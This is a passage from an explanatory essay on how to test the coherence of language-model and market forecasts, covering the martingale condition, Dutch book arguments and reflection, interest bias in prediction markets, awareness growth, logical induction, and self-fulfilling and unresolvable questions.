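| Traders compete to work out what the news implies | Allow equal computing time for every forecast | No forecaster can work out everything |
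| Option prices hardly affect the payoff | Keep forecasts secret | Published forecasts can change events |
| Contracts expire | Choose questions that will resolve | Some important questions never will |

### Bets against a forecaster

If option prices are inconsistent, traders can profit, and their trades push the prices back into line. A language model loses nothing when its forecasts are inconsistent, because nobody has to bet against it. Philosophers nevertheless use imaginary bets to argue that a rational forecaster must satisfy the martingale condition. They argue that a forecaster who violates it would accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss, with the bets made on different dates.

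Suppose that on Monday a forecaster gives a 50% chance that its Tuesday forecast of rain on Friday will be 60%. Its Monday forecast also puts the chance of rain in that case at only 40%. On Monday, a trader pays the forecaster 40 cents for a ticket that pays one dollar if it rains on Friday, with a refund unless Tuesday's forecast is 60%. The trader also sells the forecaster, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays 20 cents if Tuesday's forecast is 60%. If it is, the trader sells the rain ticket back on Tuesday for 60 cents. The table gives the trader's profit in cents.

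| Trades | Tuesday's forecast is 60% | It is anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Rain ticket, bought and sold back | 20 | 0 |
| Fifth of a ticket on the forecast, sold | −10 | 10 |
| Total | 10 | 10 |

To avoid such losses, the forecaster's probability for an event A, given that its later forecast p₁ will be r, must be r itself:

P₀(A given that p₁ = r) = r.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed this rule in 1984 and called it reflection. Averaging it over the possible values of r gives the martingale condition under the forecaster's own probabilities.

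In *Distorted Reflection*, Briggs (2009) sets out the bets in full and collects six kinds of counterexample. In one, a person is about to take a drug that makes people 99% sure they can fly. Reflection would require the person to be 99% sure already. In another, someone is eating spaghetti but expects to forget this dinner. They will later give a 10% probability to having eaten spaghetti, because that is how often they eat it, but this gives them no reason to doubt what they are eating now.

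In a subtler example, a magician will tell a forecaster how a fair coin landed, and the forecaster will be completely convinced. There is a 10% chance that the magician is only guessing, in which case the report is right half the time. A forecaster who knows this now should be 95% sure of heads conditional on later being 100% sure of it, so reflection fails. But the later forecast is equally likely to be 100% or 0%, so its average is still 50%. Reflection is thus a stronger requirement than an average revision of zero.

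Briggs concludes that reflection applies only to people who are certain that they will learn nothing false and that they will respond to evidence as they now think they should. Everyone else should correct for the error they expect, which is five percentage points in the magician example. On this view, the bets against someone who expects to forget reveal self-doubt, and that person's current beliefs may still be coherent.

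Philosophers still disagree about this. Maher also denies, in *Diachronic Rationality*, that rationality requires reflection. Rescorla (2016) says in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* that some authors think the counterexamples discredit all Dutch book arguments that use bets on different dates. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* objects that Briggs's test for separating self-doubt from incoherence sets the standard for coherence too high. The practical lesson for a forecasting system is less controversial. A system that expects to forget something should not change today's forecast, but the forgetting is still a fault because users will get a worse forecast later.

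The Dutch book above also requires the forecaster to state its opinion of its own next forecast, which ordinary logs don't contain. *The diachronic Bayesian* (Vovk, 2024) proves that without such opinions, no sequence of forecasts lets a bettor profit without risk, provided the forecasts never rule out any outcome. However erratic the forecasts are, a coherent forecaster could have made them in response to unrecorded news. For example, a coherent forecaster's probability can fall from 80% to 20% if it had an 80% chance of rising to 95% instead. The earlier arbitrage with rain tickets at 80 and 20 cents worked because traders knew the pattern in advance.

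Vovk therefore uses bets that risk little and may gain a lot. If the forecast of rain falls from 80% on Monday to 20% on Tuesday every week, a tester can buy tickets against rain for 20 cents and sell them a day later for 80 cents. This quadruples the tester's money every week, so one dollar becomes more than a million dollars in ten weeks.

The tester needs only imaginary money. Vovk (2023), in *Logic of subjective probability*, suggests treating growth in the tester's stake from one dollar to more than ten as strong evidence against the forecaster, and to more than 100 as decisive. The tester can also bet on quantities that nobody trades, such as Friday's temperature, using imaginary futures contracts that pay the change in the forecast from one day to the next.

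Simulated bets can therefore detect the same faults as real ones, but they do not correct them. Traders correct prices in an option market, but developers would have to correct the forecasts, for instance by rewarding consistency in training.

### Market prices and beliefs

Option prices give risk-neutral probabilities, which are adjusted for traders' attitudes to risk. This adjustment does no harm in finance, where the aim is to price one contract consistently with others. But someone who uses a prediction market to grade or train a forecaster wants the probability without this adjustment.

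Interest causes a further problem. In ordinary option pricing, we can remove its effect by discounting at a known rate, but prediction markets may have no such rate. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) gives the example of a Polymarket question on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. For months, a ticket that paid one dollar if this did not happen cost about 96 cents. A buyer would earn about 4.2%, but only after locking up the money for most of the year. The price could therefore be 96 cents even if every trader was certain of the outcome, and it would then drift up to a dollar without any news.

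Gebele and Matthes model the price as

P = E[X] D(τ),

where X is the payoff, τ is the time until settlement and D is a discount factor that approaches 1 as τ approaches zero. This model cannot hold for both sides of a question if traders can exchange a "yes" ticket and a "no" ticket for one dollar at any time. If the "no" ticket costs 96 cents, the "yes" ticket must then cost about 4 cents, even if the event is impossible. The delay therefore pushes prices towards 50%, and this effect fades as settlement approaches. Suppose it reduces every price's distance from 50% by 8%, as it does here. The changes in price from then until settlement will have a martingale score of about 0.087, which looks like entrenchment even if every trader is coherent.

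For Polymarket tickets priced at 90 cents or more, Gebele and Matthes found that the average payoff exceeded the price by an extra 1.7 cents for every 100 days until settlement. Adjusting for the discount, which they estimated averaged 3% to 7% a year, removed 48% to 88% of this effect. The original effect may be exaggerated because they excluded markets that later reversed sharply, and leaving out the largest falls makes the remaining prices rise on average.

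*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) recounts a similar explanation by Antweiler. If a ticket is worth 20 cents, someone who buys it at 18 expects to earn 11%. Someone who bets against it at 22 has to put up 78 cents and expects to earn less than 3%. When money is tied up for years, the second trade is much less attractive, so low prices tend to be too high. By the same reasoning, high prices tend to be too low.

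Estimates of this bias vary widely. Page and Clemen found biases of 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points in data from 1,787 markets on Intrade. Maresca found a bias of 0.72 points over two years in a simulated market with language models as traders. In the simulation, paying interest on open positions removed about 83% of the loss of accuracy. Kalshi has paid such interest since 2024, and Polymarket has paid it on some markets since 2025. Language models may not trade as people do, but the older data come from Intrade, which did not pay interest on open positions.

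*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that long-range prices on Kalshi and Polymarket were too close to 50% in every subject area it examined. It measures this with a calibration slope, which is one for calibrated prices, higher for prices too close to 50%, and lower for prices that are too extreme. For sports, the slope was between 0.90 and 1.10 in the last 48 hours, but reached 1.74 more than a month ahead. Weather prices were too extreme in the last 48 hours, with slopes between 0.69 and 0.97. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) found that sports prices do not behave like probabilities in a contract's final minutes, and that Kalshi's parlays, which pay only if several results all occur, are overpriced relative to the product of the separate prices.

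The simplest remedy is to leave market prices out of both the prompt and the test, since a forecaster's own probabilities include no discount for interest or premium for risk. If researchers need prices as a benchmark, they can estimate the interest discount from nearly certain contracts that settle at about the same time. For events decades away, such contracts may not exist, and the risk premium is even harder to measure.

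### Lost information and new models

Past option prices remain on record, and anyone who remembers useful information can profit by trading on it. A language model that starts each forecast from scratch has no comparable safeguard against losing information from earlier ones.

Suppose a system finds an important document and correctly gives an event a 90% chance. Next week's run has a one-in-four chance of missing the document and giving 50%. The expected forecast next week is 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80%, but today's forecast should stay at 90%. A forecasting system could easily encounter this version of the spaghetti example.

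Information missing only from the record does not cause this problem. As Vovk points out, a weather forecaster learns much more each day than whether it rained, including readings from weather stations around the world. Nobody could list all of this in advance, but a coherent forecaster's probabilities are still a martingale, because the proof requires only that the forecaster's own information grow.

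A new version of a model raises a different question, which is whether its forecasts should agree with the old version's. Briggs reports David Christensen's view that beliefs held at different times need not agree, just as two people's beliefs need not. Briggs replies that nobody could reason or plan if their earlier and later selves had no more in common than two strangers. That is a good reply for one person, but two versions of a model may be more like two people. If the old version gives 70% and the new one gives 60% on the same day with the same documents, the ten-point fall is not a response to news.

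Researchers can run both versions of the model on the day of the change and exclude the difference between their forecasts from the revisions. It is better to use one version throughout, with the saved evidence and repeated runs suggested earlier, because any predictable revisions that remain will be harder to attribute to lost documents or random variation. However, people who run public forecasting services will want to use better models as they appear, so their published records will still contain jumps between versions.

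### Possibilities that nobody considered

An option's payoff follows a fixed formula, so it is known for every possible share price. But open-ended questions may have outcomes the forecaster has never considered. Steele and Stefánsson call this limited awareness in *Beyond Uncertainty*. For example, when Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, nobody took climate change into account, although it later became one of the best reasons to prefer hydropower to coal.

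*Awareness revision and belief extension* (Roussos, 2024) explains that standard Bayesian theory cannot handle a completely new possibility, because it treats all learning as an update of earlier probabilities. Reverse Bayesianism, a partial solution, keeps the ratios between the old probabilities the same. Suppose a forecaster gives Anna a 60% chance and Ben a 40% chance of becoming party leader. Then Clara unexpectedly joins the contest and gets 30%. Keeping the old ratio leaves 42% for Anna and 28% for Ben. But this rule fails if, for instance, most of Clara's supporters would otherwise have backed Ben, because Ben's chance should then fall by a larger proportion than Anna's.

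The forecaster could have prepared for this by reserving 10% for "somebody else".

| Winner | First forecast | If Clara stands (chance 1/3) | If nobody else stands (chance 2/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 54% | 42% | 60% |
| Ben | 36% | 28% | 40% |
| Somebody else | 10% | 30% | 0% |

Each row is now a martingale. Anna's expected forecast, for example, is 1/3 × 42% + 2/3 × 60% = 54%. The forecaster only had to judge how likely a serious new candidate was, and could do that without having heard of Clara.

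Many philosophers regard such catch-all categories as defective. De Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* disagrees with them, arguing that standard Bayesian theory is well suited to growing awareness, which the theory treats as a refinement of the existing possibilities. Steele and Stefánsson accept that new ideas can change beliefs radically and unpredictably, but argue that people can still anticipate growth in their awareness. In a talk on this work, Stefánsson argued that rationality hardly restricts how we respond to a new idea, but strictly limits how we can expect to respond to ideas we haven't encountered yet. Steele and Stefánsson's book includes a Dutch book argument for a version of reflection that covers anticipated growth in awareness.

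The martingale condition therefore still makes sense for a forecaster's expectations. But even in the best experiment, a real record may contain a large revision that the forecaster could not have prepared for, and if many questions depend on the same surprise, the revisions will look predictable.

Yes-or-no questions cover every outcome, since even an unimagined cause must lead to a yes or a no. But people may dispute which answer is correct. On Polymarket, anyone can propose an outcome, which becomes final after two hours unless someone challenges it, and disputed cases can go to a vote. The forecaster must therefore predict the ruling as well as the event. If an event has a 90% chance of happening, and the judges would rule "yes" 80% of the time if it happened and never if it didn't, the right forecast for a "yes" ruling is 72%. Clear criteria bring this probability closer to that of the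 event itself.

### Thinking without news

A forecast can also change because the forecaster has thought for longer. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) considers the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit can reasonably give a probability of 10%. But the digit follows from the definition of π, so standard probability theory requires a perfectly coherent forecaster to give 0% or 100% even before doing the calculation.

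Traders cannot work out everything either, but those who calculate faster can profit at the expense of the others. Garrabrant and colleagues use this idea to define a logical inductor. An algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them every day, while a slower process proves or disproves the statements. Each probability is the price of a ticket that pays one dollar if the statement is true. The algorithm is a logical inductor if no trader with limited losses can make unlimited profits using a strategy that a computer can carry out reasonably quickly. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that such algorithms exist.

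The probabilities for any given statement must eventually settle down. If they moved between 40% and 60% forever, a trader could repeatedly buy at 40 cents and sell at 60. Logical inductors also satisfy a version of the martingale condition:

Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ[P_f(n)(φₙ)].

Here φₙ is a statement to which the algorithm assigns a probability on day n, and f(n) is a later day. The difference between the two sides tends to zero as n grows, so the algorithm eventually learns not to expect further computation to raise or lower its probabilities on average. For example, a 10% forecast about a digit of π might become 100% in a tenth of cases and 0% in the rest.

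This guarantee concerns only the long run. A longer paper, *Logical Induction* (2016), shows that a logical inductor could set every probability to zero on day 23 and still be a logical inductor. No finite record of an algorithm's probabilities can therefore show that it isn't a logical inductor. The known algorithm also uses computing resources too inefficiently to be a practical forecasting system.

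A forecaster's expected change can also be zero when its later beliefs won't be sensible. Suppose it gives a statement 50%, but expects to work out the answer and then believe the opposite. Its expected later forecast is still 50%. Logical inductors avoid this through a separate property called self-trust. Roughly, if a logical inductor expects to give a statement at least 95% in the future, it should treat that as a reason to give it at least 95% now. The condition has to be somewhat imprecise to avoid paradoxes about statements that refer to the algorithm's own probabilities.

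In tests of real forecasters, the trader's strategy must be easy to compute, because it would be unfair to fault a forecaster for missing a pattern that only a much larger computer could find. But a simple rule should not be able to predict the forecaster's revisions. The martingale score tests one such rule. If forecasts of 70% rise to 75% on average after more thought, the forecaster could have added the five points without doing any more thinking.

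Researchers can allow the same amount of computation for every forecast, so that the effect of extra computation is not mistaken for the effect of news. They still cannot completely separate the effects of news and reasoning, because a news report may prompt a new inference from evidence the model already had.

### Forecasts that affect the outcome

Option pricing usually assumes that the price of an option does not affect the share price, but forecasts of public events may influence the events they predict. When using forecasts to choose actions, Vovk makes the related assumption that the actions don't affect later events or forecasts.

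Suppose a published forecast p of a water shortage encourages people to save water, which reduces the chance of a shortage to

g(p) = 60% − p/2.

If the forecaster ignores this effect and publishes 60%, the chance falls to 30%. The only correct forecast is 40%, because g(40%) = 40%. If g is continuous, a correct forecast always exists, because g(p) − p is at least zero when p is 0% and at most zero when p is 100%, so it must equal zero for some p.

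When publishing a forecast affects the outcome, more than one forecast can be correct. Suppose depositors panic if a published forecast gives their bank more than a 50% chance of failing, and the bank has a 90% chance of failing if they panic and a 10% chance if they don't. Forecasts of 10% and 90% are then both correct once published. Either can be calibrated and satisfy the martingale condition, so neither test gives the forecaster a reason to choose the one that avoids a panic.

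If people respond to a forecast only once it reaches a threshold, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose a government acts whenever the forecast chance of a disaster is at least 50%, and acting cuts the actual chance from 70% to 20%. Any forecast below 50% is then too low, and any forecast of 50% or more is too high.

Garrabrant and colleagues study a mathematical version of this problem, using statements that are each true exactly when the forecaster gives them a probability below 80%. A logical inductor's probabilities for a series of such statements approach 80%. They get so close that a trader with limited computing power cannot tell which side of 80% the next one will fall on, so the statement appears to have an 80% chance of being true. In the disaster example, a forecast of 50% could also be correct if the government sometimes read it as slightly above the threshold and sometimes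 as slightly below. The government would have to act 40% of the time, because 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 70% = 50%.

An experiment can avoid these effects by keeping the forecasts secret until the questions resolve. A public forecaster could instead give separate probabilities for what will happen if the government acts and if it doesn't. But if several forecasts would each be self-fulfilling, the forecaster still has to choose between them, and that choice depends on which outcome people want as well as on probability.

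### Questions that never resolve

An option has an expiry date, after which everyone knows its payoff, but a forecasting question may never get an answer, because its wording is too vague or the organisation that was supposed to judge it has closed.

The martingale condition doesn't require a question to resolve, so we can test revisions against it even on questions that never do, although we can't check calibration. For example, some mathematical statements can be neither proved nor disproved from the chosen axioms. *Logical Induction* shows that a logical inductor's probability for such a statement settles strictly between 0% and 100%.

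If the organisers refund all bets when they cancel a question, the fair price of a ticket is the probability of the event, given that the question resolves. This conditional probability need not be a martingale, even for a coherent forecaster.

Suppose a panel will report in 2040 on whether a policy worked, if the panel still exists. The news next month is equally likely to be good or bad.

| News | Chance that the panel reports | Chance of "yes" if it reports |
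|---|---|---|
| Good | 100% | 80% |
| Bad | 20% | 40% |

Today there is a 60% chance that the panel will report and a 44% chance that it will report "yes". The probability of "yes", given a report, is therefore 44/60, or about 73%. The average of next month's possible conditional probabilities is 60%, so the forecast is expected to fall by 13 points. Yet nobody can expect to profit from this, because the organisers will refund most of the bets if the news is bad.

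Researchers can avoid the problem by asking separately for the probability that the panel will report and the probability that it will report "yes". A coherent forecaster's answers to both questions are martingales, even if the panel never reports.

A question that is too vague for any panel to judge is harder to repair. We could replace "Will AI transform the economy by 2050?" with "Will economic growth exceed 10% in any year before 2050?" The new question has a clear answer, but growth could exceed 10% for other reasons, and AI could transform the economy without such growth. So even if the growth forecasts were consistent, we would learn little about whether the forecaster's beliefs about the original question were consistent.
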